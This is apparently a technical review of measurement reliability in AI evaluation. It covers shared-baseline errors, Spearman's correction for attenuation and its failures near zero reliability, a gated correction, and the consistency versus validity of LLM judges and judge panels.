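Suppose the runs have no shared effect, so T is zero. If the base model's propensity is 5% on every problem and it makes 64 attempts at each, the baseline has a standard error of 2.7 points. If all other variation has a standard deviation of 5 points per run, eight runs have an apparent reliability of 0.70 and an apparent ceiling of 0.84. With 256 base attempts, the apparent ceiling would still be 0.61. Biologists encounter the same problem when they compare several treatments with one control. In simulations, *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods* found that measured effects were positively correlated when they used the same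 control, but not when each had its own.

Duan checked for this by using separate baselines. For Qwen-Math, Duan used 128 of the 256 base attempts to select the problems and two sets of 64 as baselines for the two halves of the runs. For R1-Distill, Duan drew 64 new base attempts per problem and used them as the baseline for one half of the runs. The ceilings fell from 0.89 to 0.80 for R1-Distill and from 0.90 to 0.84 for Qwen-Math. The shared part of a single run's variance fell less, from 0.28 to 0.24 for R1-Distill and from 0.36 to 0.35 for Qwen-Math.

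These lower ceilings may be too low, because using smaller baselines removes the shared error but also adds noise. *Mean-Centering Alters Pathway-Based Transcriptomic Comparisons of Feline and Mouse Kidney Disease* gives the same warning about gene activity in cats. The similarity between two stages of kidney disease fell from 0.907 with shared healthy controls to a median of 0.772 when each stage was compared with a separate half of the controls, but some of that fall may be due to the smaller number of controls in each comparison.

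Duan's other results suggest that added noise matters for R1-Distill. The larger model's success rate does not use the base model's attempts, so error in a shared baseline could not directly inflate its correlation with a new run's gains. This correlation still fell from 0.38 to 0.28 with separate baselines, about the same proportion as the drop from 0.52 to 0.37 for an existing run. For Qwen-Math, the larger model's correlation barely changed (0.22 to 0.21), while an existing run's fell from 0.34 to 0.28, as expected from removing shared error.

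The appropriate ceilings therefore probably lie between the two sets of values. Using the lower ceilings would raise the share of explainable variance that the best signal captures from 0.30 to about 0.42 for R1-Distill and from 0.24 to about 0.29 for Qwen-Math. This is only a rough check, because the lower ceilings come from fewer runs and a somewhat different set of problems. With either set of ceilings, even the best signal captures less than half of the explainable variance.

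Baseline error also makes the base model's success rate look like a worse predictor of gains. If the base model solves 8% of its attempts when its propensity is 5%, its success rate is 3 points too high and the measured gain is 3 points too low. *How to Test the Association*, on brain stimulation, calls this *mathematical coupling* and explains that it lowers the correlation between a baseline and a change. If nothing truly changed and both success rates had a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation would be −0.32. Measuring the predictor and the baseline from separate attempts avoids the problem.

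A shared baseline may also affect one result from Zhang and colleagues. They gave GPT-5.4 four kinds of irrelevant text, including random web pages and earlier questions with answers. The resulting changes in accuracy had an average correlation between kinds of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. If all four kinds were compared with the same 20 answers without added text, and the changes are about as reliable for each kind as for invented words, baseline noise alone would produce correlations of about 0.08 on MMLU-Pro and 0.19 on SimpleQA. Most of the correlation on SimpleQA could then come from baseline noise.

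Comparisons between base models do not have this problem, because each model has its own baseline. On 152 problems that Duan's two base models each solved in some, but no more than half, of their attempts, the models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25. Dividing by both ceilings for these problems, 0.90 and 0.91, raises the correlation to 0.31, and the lower ceilings of 0.80 and 0.84 would raise it to 0.37. Noise therefore lowers the correlation only slightly, and which problems improve with training depends largely on the base model.

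## Difficulty scores for images, where the correction returned impossible values

Dividing by the noise ceilings changed the correlation between Duan's two base models only slightly, because the reliabilities were high. When reliabilities are low, or are estimated from few examples, the same division can produce correlations far above 1. Li and Ni got such correlations with two scores for how difficult an image is for a network to learn. Researchers use these scores to choose which images to drop from a training set.

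Li and Ni trained an image classifier with several random seeds on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. Two scores measure how difficult each image is. *EL2N* is the size of the network's prediction error on the image early in training, and *dynamic uncertainty* is how much the network's probability for the correct class fluctuates during training. Both scores vary from seed to seed, so each training seed is one replicate.

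Within each class, the researchers averaged each score over two seeds and correlated the averages across about 500 images. They estimated both scores' reliabilities from the same two seeds and applied Spearman's correction. The corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the 100 classes.

The largest corrected value was about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were negative, down to −0.06, so the researchers set a minimum of 10⁻⁹ for the product of the two reliabilities. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.76 by the square root of 10⁻⁹ gives 24,000, so its size probably reflects the chosen minimum rather than the images.

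### Dividing by a reliability near zero

The ICC estimate of reliability, 1 − MSW/MSB, is negative whenever the mean square between repeats of an image (MSW) happens to exceed the one between images (MSB). If the true values and the noise are both normally distributed, with N images and K replicates, the estimate R̂ and the true reliability R satisfy

$$\frac{1-\hat R}{1-R} \sim F_{N(K-1),\,N-1}.$$

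With 50 images, three seeds and a true reliability of 0.2, this formula gives a negative estimate about 19% of the time. With 500 images it does so about 0.2% of the time. (These two figures were calculated for this report.)

A reliability estimate that is too low but still positive distorts the corrected correlation more than one that is too high by the same amount. Suppose the true correlation is 0.40 and both reliabilities are 0.2, so the expected observed correlation is 0.08. If both estimates are too high by 0.15, the corrected value is 0.08/0.35 = 0.23, but if both are too low by 0.15, it is 0.08/0.05 = 1.6.

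An obvious precaution is to compute the correlation from one set of seeds and the reliabilities from another, so that the same accident cannot affect both. Li and Ni prove that this does not solve the problem. Writing r for the observed correlation, they show that

$$\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{r^2}{\hat R_x \hat R_y}\,\mathbf 1\{\hat R_x>0,\ \hat R_y>0\}\right] = \infty.$$

The expression inside the brackets is the squared corrected correlation, counted only when both estimated reliabilities are positive. Since the true correlation lies between −1 and 1, the corrected correlation has an infinite mean squared error if its average square is infinite.

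The proof is short. An estimated reliability is below 1, so the squared corrected value is at least r²/R̂ₓ. Suppose R̂ₓ falls in any small interval just above zero with a probability of at least c times the interval's width. The average of 1/R̂ₓ is then at least

$$c\int_0^{\delta}\frac{dt}{t} = \infty.$$

Separate seeds make r independent of R̂ₓ once the true values are fixed, but r² still has a positive average, and multiplying that by infinity gives infinity. The argument also holds when the noise isn't normally distributed, and when only one of the two measurements is noisy, as with a probe that reads the prompt.

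Any single study still gets a finite number. The chance of an estimate close to zero falls exponentially as the number of images grows, so the result is a concern for small studies with unreliable scores.

Clipping replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below −1 with −1. This makes the error finite but not small. In simulations with 50 units (the images being scored), three replicates, reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.40, the clipped correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation.

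The uncorrected correlation is too low by 0.32 on average, which contributes 0.10 to its mean squared error of 0.12. Its sampling variance contributes the other 0.02. But its standard error of 0.14 is large enough that about 29% of observed correlations are negative. Dividing one of those by a tiny reliability and clipping the result gives −1, a squared error of 1.96.

### A correction that can refuse

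Li and Ni propose a correction that applies only when the data show that both scores are reliable to some degree:

1. For each score, compute MSB/MSW and run an F-test of whether the reliability is zero, at the 10% level.
2. If either score fails the test, report the observed correlation and mark it as uncorrected.
3. If both pass, compute an upper confidence bound for each reliability, which should be at or above the true value 90% of the time.
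4. If the two reliabilities refer to a different number of replicates than the correlation does, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
5. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and clip the result to between −1 and 1.

The bound in the third step is

$$u = 1 - \frac{1-\hat R}{q},$$

where q is the upper 10% point of the F distribution given earlier. With 50 units and three replicates, q is 1.39, and a score passes the test only if its estimated reliability exceeds 0.26. If both estimates are 0.30, both bounds are 0.50, so an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.40. Spearman's formula would make it 0.67.

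The bounds also limit the correction, which in this setting can multiply the observed correlation by at most 2.12. This limit rules out absurd values, but it makes the correction too small when the true reliabilities are 0.2, because the right factor is then 5.

The table gives mean squared errors from the simulations. The first row has 50 units, three replicates, reliabilities of 0.2 for the three-replicate averages and a true correlation of 0.40. Each later row changes one of these settings.

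| Setting | Uncorrected | Clipped correction | Bootstrap floor | Gated correction | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 units | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 units | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 12% |
| True correlation 0 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 87% |
| True correlation 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 86% |

In the base setting, the gate blocks the correction 87% of the time, so the error is almost the same as with no correction. With 500 units, the gate blocks it 12% of the time, and the gated correction cuts the error from 0.105 to 0.048. The uncorrected error hardly falls with more units, because nearly all of it is attenuation.

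The *bootstrap floor* always applies a correction. It sets a minimum for each reliability, using the value that works best in datasets simulated from the estimated reliabilities. When the true correlation is 0.8, its error is 0.29, compared with 0.42 for the gated correction, which sometimes declines to correct. Declining causes a large error there because the uncorrected correlation averages only 0.16. When the true correlation is zero, there is nothing to correct, so declining adds almost no error. A researcher doesn't know in advance which case applies, so the gated correction is safer but not always more accurate, and Li and Ni do not claim that it is optimal.

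Refusing to correct some correlations also makes results harder to compare. An uncorrected 0.08 and a corrected 0.40 in the same study may describe equally strong relationships, so the uncorrected values belong beside the corrected ones.

### Errors that two scores share

Near-zero reliabilities explain the largest impossible values, but probably not most of the 70. When Li and Ni applied their test to the same classes at a looser level of 25%, only three failed. In the other 97, both estimated reliabilities must have been above about 0.06.

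Shared errors probably explain many of the remaining impossible values. Both scores came from the same training runs, so a run that happened to learn an image late could raise that image's EL2N and also change its dynamic uncertainty. Across CIFAR-100, the errors in the two scores from the same seed had a correlation of +0.28. The same problem arises when length and correctness are both measured from the same model answer.

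If r_b is the true correlation and r_w the correlation between the errors, Spearman's correction gives

$$r_b + r_w\sqrt{\frac{(1-R_x)(1-R_y)}{R_xR_y}}$$

in large samples, which follows from the formula for shared rollouts. Take a true correlation of 0.88 and an error correlation of 0.28. If the two reliabilities are equal, the corrected value exceeds 1 whenever they are below 0.70, even if the researcher knows them exactly.

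The type of ICC may have contributed too. If one seed scores every image in a class higher than the other does by the same amount, the correlation across images doesn't change, but the ICC that Li and Ni used for the correction counts the shift as noise. The estimated reliability is then too low and the correction too large, however many images the class contains. They used this version because the exact F distribution applies to it. They used another version, which removes such shifts, to describe how reliable each score is.

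The gated correction fixes neither fault. Clipping alone ensures that it returned a value between −1 and 1 in every class. With about 500 images, the upper bounds are at most 0.06 above the estimates, so many classes may have ended up at exactly 1. Li and Ni present the class results as a demonstration of the failure, not as corrected estimates.

To avoid shared errors, they computed EL2N from one seed, dynamic uncertainty from a second, and the reliabilities from two others, using all 50,000 images. The observed correlation was 0.64, and the gated correction raised it to 0.88. With so many images, the bounds nearly equal the estimates, so the gated correction is close to Spearman's ordinary correction. Applying the ordinary correction to all 12 ways of assigning the four seeds gave values from 0.89 to 0.98. That range shows how much the choice of seeds matters, but it is not a confidence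 interval, because the 12 estimates share data.

When the two scores came from the same seeds, the estimate was 0.94. Over eight seeds, the single-seed reliabilities were 0.58 for EL2N and 0.84 for dynamic uncertainty, which correspond to 0.73 and 0.91 for two-seed averages. With these reliabilities, the formula above predicts an inflation of about 0.05. Adding seeds reduces the inflation. In a simulation with single-seed reliabilities of 0.5 and an error correlation of 0.3, the inflation was 0.15 with two seeds and halved each time the number of seeds doubled.

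### Replicate or setting

Every reliability depends on the choice of what to average over. Li and Ni give a rule for making this choice before the analysis. If the reported result specifies a condition, they treat that condition as a separate setting, which they call a protocol. For example, "two-shot accuracy" specifies the number of solved examples in the prompt, so two-shot results should not be averaged with zero-shot results. A condition is a replicate if the result does not specify it and its values are interchangeable. When in doubt, they treat a condition as a setting.

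They tested the rule on 15 open language models and the 2,365 four-option questions of ARC-Easy. They read each model's answer from its output probabilities, so repeating a prompt always gave the same answer and rollouts could not serve as replicates. They instead used 16 versions of the prompt as replicates, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the options.

Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without solved examples but lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points, which matches neither setting. Across four benchmarks, the ranking reversed in this way for 16 of 270 pairs of models, and averaging produced a single winner for 15 of those pairs.

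In simulated benchmarks where both settings had the same ranking, comparing pairs separately in each setting identified the winner for 89.5% of them, while averaging the settings did so for nearly all. When the ranking reversed between settings, averaging produced a false overall winner for 64.6% of pairs, and the separate comparison never did.

Llama-3.2-3B was involved in 15 of the 16 reversals. With the options in their original order, its two-shot accuracy was between 75% and 78% for three of the wordings and 37% for the fourth. In a further test, the researchers presented the same two examples as earlier turns of the conversation, and accuracy was about 89% for all four wordings. The label "two-shot" therefore omits how the examples were presented, which can affect accuracy. The rule works only if the researcher checks the separate results before trusting the average.

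When the replicates are training seeds, activations also need to be aligned between networks. Li and Ni trained three networks on CIFAR-100 and correlated each activation dimension between seeds across test images. The average correlation was 0.003, because nothing makes a given dimension represent the same feature in two separately trained networks. They then used half of the images to find the rotation that best matched one network's activations to another's, and the average correlation on the other half was 0.813. Without this alignment, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the activations were almost pure noise.

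### Spearman's own values above 1

In a second paper of 1904, on general intelligence, Spearman tested how well 24 village schoolchildren could tell apart shades, weights and musical pitches. He compared the results with three rankings of the children's intelligence. A sensory test and an intelligence ranking correlated 0.38 on average. The intelligence rankings correlated 0.55 with one another, and the sensory tests 0.25. Spearman used these last two figures as the reliabilities:

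$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.55\times 0.25}} \approx 1.01.$$

(The rounded figures give 1.02.) A second formula, based on how much the correlation rises when lists are averaged, gave 1.04 with all three lists and 0.96 with two at a time. At another school, the two formulas gave 1.04 and 0.96. Spearman averaged the results for each school, got 1.00 both times, and concluded that what the intelligence rankings have in common "wholly coincides" with what the sensory tests have in common.

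With only 24 children, the figure of 0.25 is very uncertain. The corrected correlation would be 0.87 if the figure were 0.35, and 1.32 if it were 0.15.

The paper also shows how much the corrected value depends on the choice of replicate. Spearman had not repeated any sensory test with these children, so the 0.25 is a correlation between different senses. Using it as a reliability counts everything specific to sight, touch or hearing as noise. Spearman had earlier corrected the same 0.38 for measurement error alone, assuming a reliability of 0.64 for every test and ranking, and got 0.60. That value describes how closely one sense is related to one kind of intelligence, while the 1.01 is about what the senses and the rankings share.

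Spearman knew that the first formula could give values above 1, which he called "therefore impossible". He explained that supposed repeats of one measurement sometimes measure different things, so they agree too little and the reliability comes out too low. A class-wide shift between two training seeds has the same effect.

### Whether to report corrected values

Psychologists still disagree about what to do with corrected correlations. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting values above 1 as 1.0. Capping them makes their average too low. If the true correlation is 1 and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, the capped estimates average 0.96.

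The main reason to report corrected values, which Schumacker takes from a 1996 article by Muchinsky, is that they show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two quantities really are weakly related. Muchinsky also cautions that correction does not improve the measurements or their power to predict, that corrected values are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones, and that they are unsuitable for hypothesis tests.

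*Procedures in employment psychology* explicitly warns against using the corrected value instead of the uncorrected one to predict one variable from another. An employer has to work with the test scores that applicants actually get. Similarly, someone using a probe to guess whether the next answer will be right gets the accuracy that the observed correlation implies.

The correction also raises the correlation more when the scores are less reliable. An observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.34 if the scores have a reliability of 0.8, and 0.42 if the reliability is 0.5. A researcher who underestimates the reliability will therefore overestimate the corrected correlation.

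These objections are good reasons to put the observed correlation first, but they don't rule out the correction. A claim about how well activations track propensity needs the correction, because the observed correlation also depends on how many rollouts the researcher sampled. Such a claim should come with the observed correlation, the reliabilities, what they were averaged over, and the uncapped corrected value.

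It also needs an interval. *Correction for attenuation*, a short review, notes that there is a large literature on corrected values above 1 but little on inference. If the reliability is well estimated, an approximate standard error is enough. For a probe with no sampling noise of its own, let r be the observed correlation, R̂ the estimated reliability of the scores and r_c the corrected correlation. If the errors in r and R̂ are independent,

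$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(r_c)}{r_c}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(r)}{r}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\hat R)}{2\hat R}\right)^2.$$

Suppose 400 prompts give an observed correlation of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.04, and the reliability is 0.33 with a standard error of 0.04. The corrected correlation is 0.78, with a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.94. Most of the uncertainty comes from the observed correlation.

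This approximation fails when the reliability could plausibly be close to zero. Li and Ni tried a Fieller-type interval, a standard method for the ratio of two noisy quantities. It contained the true correlation at least as often as it should, but with reliabilities of 0.2 its average width was 1.9, nearly the whole range from −1 to 1. That width accurately reflects the uncertainty in the corrected correlation and supports the decision not to correct.

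### What changes with 0/1 rollouts

The simulations used normally distributed true values and noise of equal variance for every unit. Neither condition holds for rollouts scored 0 or 1, whose noise variance is p(1−p) and so depends on the prompt's propensity, p.

The corrected value itself does not require equal variances, because the correction uses only the average noise variance. Li and Ni also checked their reliability estimates for 0/1 answers against a Beta-binomial model, and the two sets of estimates agreed to within 0.05 for 14 of 15 models. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose collapse on some two-shot prompts breaks the Beta-binomial model's assumption that all prompt versions are interchangeable.

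The confidence bounds are more vulnerable to noise that varies with the score. When this variation was strong in Li and Ni's simulations, bounds designed to cover the true reliability 90% of the time did so only 79–84% of the time. Resampling whole units, with all their replicates, raised this to 87%. The gated correction therefore computes the rank correlation between units' average scores and the variances of their replicates. If this is above 0.5 or below −0.5, it also computes a resampled bound and uses the larger of the two bounds.

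For 0/1 rollouts, this check can miss the problem. The variance rises with the success rate up to one half and then falls. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between success rate and variance is about zero, even though the noise depends entirely on the success rate. If every success rate is below one half, as with a rare behavior, the rank correlation is 1. Using the resampled bound for all 0/1 data would be simpler.

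The F-test should hold up better because its null hypothesis is that the reliability is zero, which means every prompt has the same propensity and so the same noise variance. But the test becomes fragile when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model is run three times on each of 100 prompts and shows the behavior in 3 of the 300 rollouts. If the three cases come from different prompts, the estimated reliability of a prompt's average is −0.02. If two come from the same prompt, the estimate is 0.60, which easily passes the test. Even when all prompts have the same propensity, two of the three cases will share a prompt about 2% of the time.

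The proof of infinite error does not strictly apply to 0/1 scores. With a fixed number of prompts and rollouts, these scores can produce only finitely many reliability estimates, so the positive estimates cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. The average error over the positive estimates is therefore finite, though it can still be very large. If the estimate is exactly zero, the corrected value is undefined.

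Many probe studies are large enough to avoid these difficulties. With 2,000 prompts, five rollouts each and uniform propensities, the reliability is 0.71 and the normal formula gives an upper bound of 0.73. Using the upper bound changes the corrected correlation by less than 1%. But with 30 prompts and propensities clustered around one half, as in Beta(5, 5), the reliability of five rollouts is 0.33, and the scores would pass the F-test only a little more than half the time.

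## Model judges that repeat their own mistakes

Behaviors such as flattery have no answer key, so researchers have a judge model score each answer. The judge may make the same mistake every time it scores a given answer. Any method that estimates reliability from repeated scores will count that mistake as signal, so the estimate can be precise and still describe the wrong quantity.

### Noise from the answer and from the verdict

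A judged score has two sources of randomness. The model under study could have written a different answer, and the judge could have given the same answer a different verdict. If the model answers each prompt K times and the judge scores each answer M times, the variance of the average score across prompts is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = T + \frac{A}{K} + \frac{V}{KM}.$$

T is the variance between prompts in expected score, averaged over possible answers and verdicts. A is the variance between answers to the same prompt in their expected verdicts, and V is the variance between verdicts on the same answer. Sampling more answers reduces both noise terms, because each new answer also gets a new verdict. Judging the same answer again reduces only the term with V.

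If the three variances are equal, the results are:

| Answers per prompt | Verdicts per answer | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

In this example, two verdicts on the same answer correlate 0.67 across prompts, while verdicts on two different answers to the same prompt correlate 0.33. The ceiling for a single verdict is 0.58, but a researcher who estimated reliability by re-judging the same answers would put it at 0.82. Averaging unlimited verdicts on one answer per prompt would raise the ceiling only to 0.71.

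*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured similar components with five judge models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. For answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance was 1.53 between questions and 0.27 between answers to the same question. The residual variance of 1.49 combined noise in the verdicts with differences in how the judges reacted to particular questions and answers. If the residual behaves like independent noise, five judge calls give a reliability of 0.73 when all five judges score the same answer and 0.81 when each scores a different answer. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated variance between answers was zero, so judging new answers would improve reliability no more than collecting new verdicts on the same answer.

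### Fifty verdicts on the same answers

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge the same fixed answers repeatedly. Each judge compared two answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times, and also rated every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The *flip rate* is the share of a task's 50 comparison verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but the judges' medians were 4% and 6%. For each judge, 8 of the 29 tasks had a flip rate above 20%. The highest was 56%, which is possible because a judge could also declare a tie.

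Some of these flips have causes other than sampling noise. Yagubyan randomized the order of the two answers on each trial, so a judge that favors the first-listed answer will also flip. At temperature zero, the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in the provider's systems, but the changes in order could also explain some of them.

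For the 1-to-10 ratings, the ICC of a single rating was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both answers to each task were deliberately good, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4, and this narrow range of quality lowers the ICC. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging 20 ratings would raise the ICCs to 0.96 and 0.99.

Yagubyan also checked how often the majority of a few randomly chosen comparisons matched the majority of all 50. A single comparison matched 86.6% of the time, while the majority of 3 matched about 90% of the time, of 11 95%, and of 20 97%. The agreement rate barely rises beyond about 20 comparisons, because the majority is already stable on most tasks and stabilizes very slowly on the rest. On the 15 tasks with flip rates of at least 10%, it took 15 comparisons to reach 90% agreement, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95% on the hardest of these.

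The curve shows how quickly a judge's majority verdict stabilizes, not how often it is right. Yagubyan counts minority verdicts as incorrect, but the study has no independent record of which answer was better. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 tasks. On the other seven, at least one judge's majority verdict was wrong, and running that judge more times would mostly have produced the same verdict.

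### Ten verdicts that count as fewer than two

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, compared repeated verdicts with human labels. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged candidate answers under three prompts. Under two of them, the models judged whether the candidate answer agreed with a reference answer. Under the third, they judged whether it was correct without seeing the reference. Each model gave ten verdicts per prompt on each of 250 items, 150 from the VerifyBench benchmark and 100 from its harder version.

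The researchers calculated the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same item, using only items with the same human label. If one verdict has variance v, the average of N verdicts has variance

$$\frac{v}{N}\,[1+(N-1)\rho],$$

because each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of verdicts contributes a covariance of ρv. The average of n independent verdicts would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of verdicts:

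$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number of independent verdicts approaches 1/ρ as N grows. For Qwen3-8B on VerifyBench with the benchmark's own prompt, ρ was 0.711. Ten verdicts therefore count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.711) = 1.35 independent ones, twenty count as 1.38, and no number of verdicts can count as more than 1/0.711 = 1.41.

Across the 21 combinations of model and prompt on VerifyBench, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. When the harder version of the benchmark is included, an unlimited number of verdicts would be equivalent to between 1.04 and 3.13 independent ones, assuming that further verdicts correlate as strongly as the first ten.

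### Reliable verdicts and correct verdicts

Yagubyan's results suggest that 20 verdicts are nearly enough, while Zhang and Martinez found that ten are worth fewer than two. The same correlation can produce both results. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of N verdicts within a group of items with the same label is

$$R_N = \rho\, n_{\text{eff}}.$$

For Qwen3-8B, the average of ten verdicts within such a group has a reliability of 0.711 × 1.35 = 0.96, which is ρ times the effective number of independent verdicts. A higher ρ makes the average more repeatable but reduces the effective number.

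Yagubyan's target is the judge's own long-run verdict, which repeated verdicts approach, whereas Zhang and Martinez's is the human label. A judge that made no mistakes would give the same verdict on every item with the same label, so any difference in verdicts between those items that persists across repeated runs is a repeated error.

The effect on a noise ceiling can be calculated from the Qwen3-8B results, in which the model's false acceptance and false rejection rates added up to 0.177. The table is based on the assumptions that the two rates are equal and that half of the items are correct.

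| Verdicts per item | Reliability from repeats | Ceiling from repeats | Correlation with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.86 |
| Endless | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

A probe that tracked the true label perfectly would correlate at 0.86 with the average of ten verdicts, so a researcher who relied on the ceiling of 0.995 would wrongly conclude that the probe was imperfect. A probe trained on the judge's verdicts could exceed 0.86 by learning to predict the judge's errors, perhaps from the length of the answer.

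*Validity* here means the correlation between the judge's long-run score and the behavior itself. Verdict noise is unrelated to the behavior, so the ceiling for a perfect probe of the behavior is

$$r_{\max} = \text{validity} \times \sqrt{R},$$

where R is the reliability estimated from repeats. In the example this is 0.864 × 0.995 = 0.86. Spearman's correction removes only the second factor, so the corrected value describes how well the probe tracks the judge's long-run score.

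Sampling new answers removes some repeated mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 5% of good ones, whatever the prompt. A prompt with propensity p then has a long-run judged rate of 0.10 + 0.85p. This rate is linear in p, so its correlation with the true propensity is 1, and the judge's mistakes average out over new answers like other noise. The slope from regressing the score on a probe would still be 15% too low. New answers do not help when the error rates differ between prompts, for example because the judge always misreads answers on one topic.

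Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a reliability coefficient can reveal little about a judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. It marked 10.4% of missing points as present and 0.1% of present points as missing. KR-20, a reliability coefficient that treats the checklist items as repeated measurements, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free ones. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered it to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within answers, which raised it again. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

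Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy in essay grading. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times. Nine models reached a reliability of 0.80 with one call and the other three needed two, but the models' scores correlated only 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. Errors in the human scores also lower these correlations. On three of four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, even the best model had a larger error than the second rater.

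### Several judges instead of one

Averaging scores from different judges can reduce mistakes that a single judge would repeat. In Sunkavalli's data, the variance between essays that all judges shared was 14,552. Judges' particular reactions to essays and essay topics added 3,716, and differences between repeated calls added 1,877. If one judge were called 12 times and its scores averaged, 79% of the variance in the result would be shared by the panel, compared with 97% if 12 judges were called once each (both calculated for this report). *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger difference between the two kinds of noise for emotional-support conversations, with 0.095 between runs of one judge and 1.439 between judges.

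Judges also differ in severity. Sunkavalli's judges differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and switching to a newer version of a judge shifted scores by up to 133 points. A constant shift doesn't affect a correlation if the same judges score every prompt, but it adds noise if different judges score different prompts. Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges evenly over prompts and answers, which cancels these shifts in a model's overall score. To cancel them in a correlation across prompts, a researcher can give each prompt its own full rotation of judges or subtract each judge's average score.

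A panel of judges cannot remove mistakes that its members share. The effective-number formula also applies to a panel, with ρ as the average correlation between the judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority of 100 human labels. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 independent ones, and an unlimited number of similar judges would count as about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

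The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best judge and 67.5% for the average judge. Kohli emphasizes how little the panel improved on the best judge, but identifying that judge requires human labels. Methods that weight judges by their estimated accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when they used the correct labels.

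Judges from different developers can also make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
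| The same three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok all misjudged the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding the five weaker models to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, but the three-judge panel was still the most accurate. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, though, the eleven-judge panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The effective number measures how much averaging reduces variance, so it isn't enough on its own to pick the most accurate panel.

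Errors in the benchmark's labels may explain part of the 0.56, because accurate judges all appear to be wrong when the label is wrong. For example, if 3% of labels are wrong and each judge errs independently on 5% of pairs, the judges' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors barely changed the correlation for ten open-weight judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that label errors matter less.

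Evidence is mixed on whether judges from different developers share fewer mistakes. Among frontier judges, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among the Gemini models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, the correlation was 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) conclude that a mix of vendors matters more than the number of judges. They weight each judge by its agreement with the rest of the panel, which needs no human labels, and their ranking of 13 models had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the correct one. This weighting removes judges that answer at random, but if most of the panel shares a mistake, it gives less weight to the judge that is right.

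### Human labels and error rates

A researcher can estimate the judge's validity from a random sample of answers that people have scored. With 100 labeled answers, a judge–human correlation of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.06. Human scores are noisy too, so this correlation needs Spearman's correction. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.70 and the judge's verdict noise is negligible, the validity is 0.60/√0.70 = 0.72. This estimate is too high if the people and the judge share errors, such as a preference for long answers. If the sample covers enough prompts, the researcher can also correlate the probe with the human scores.

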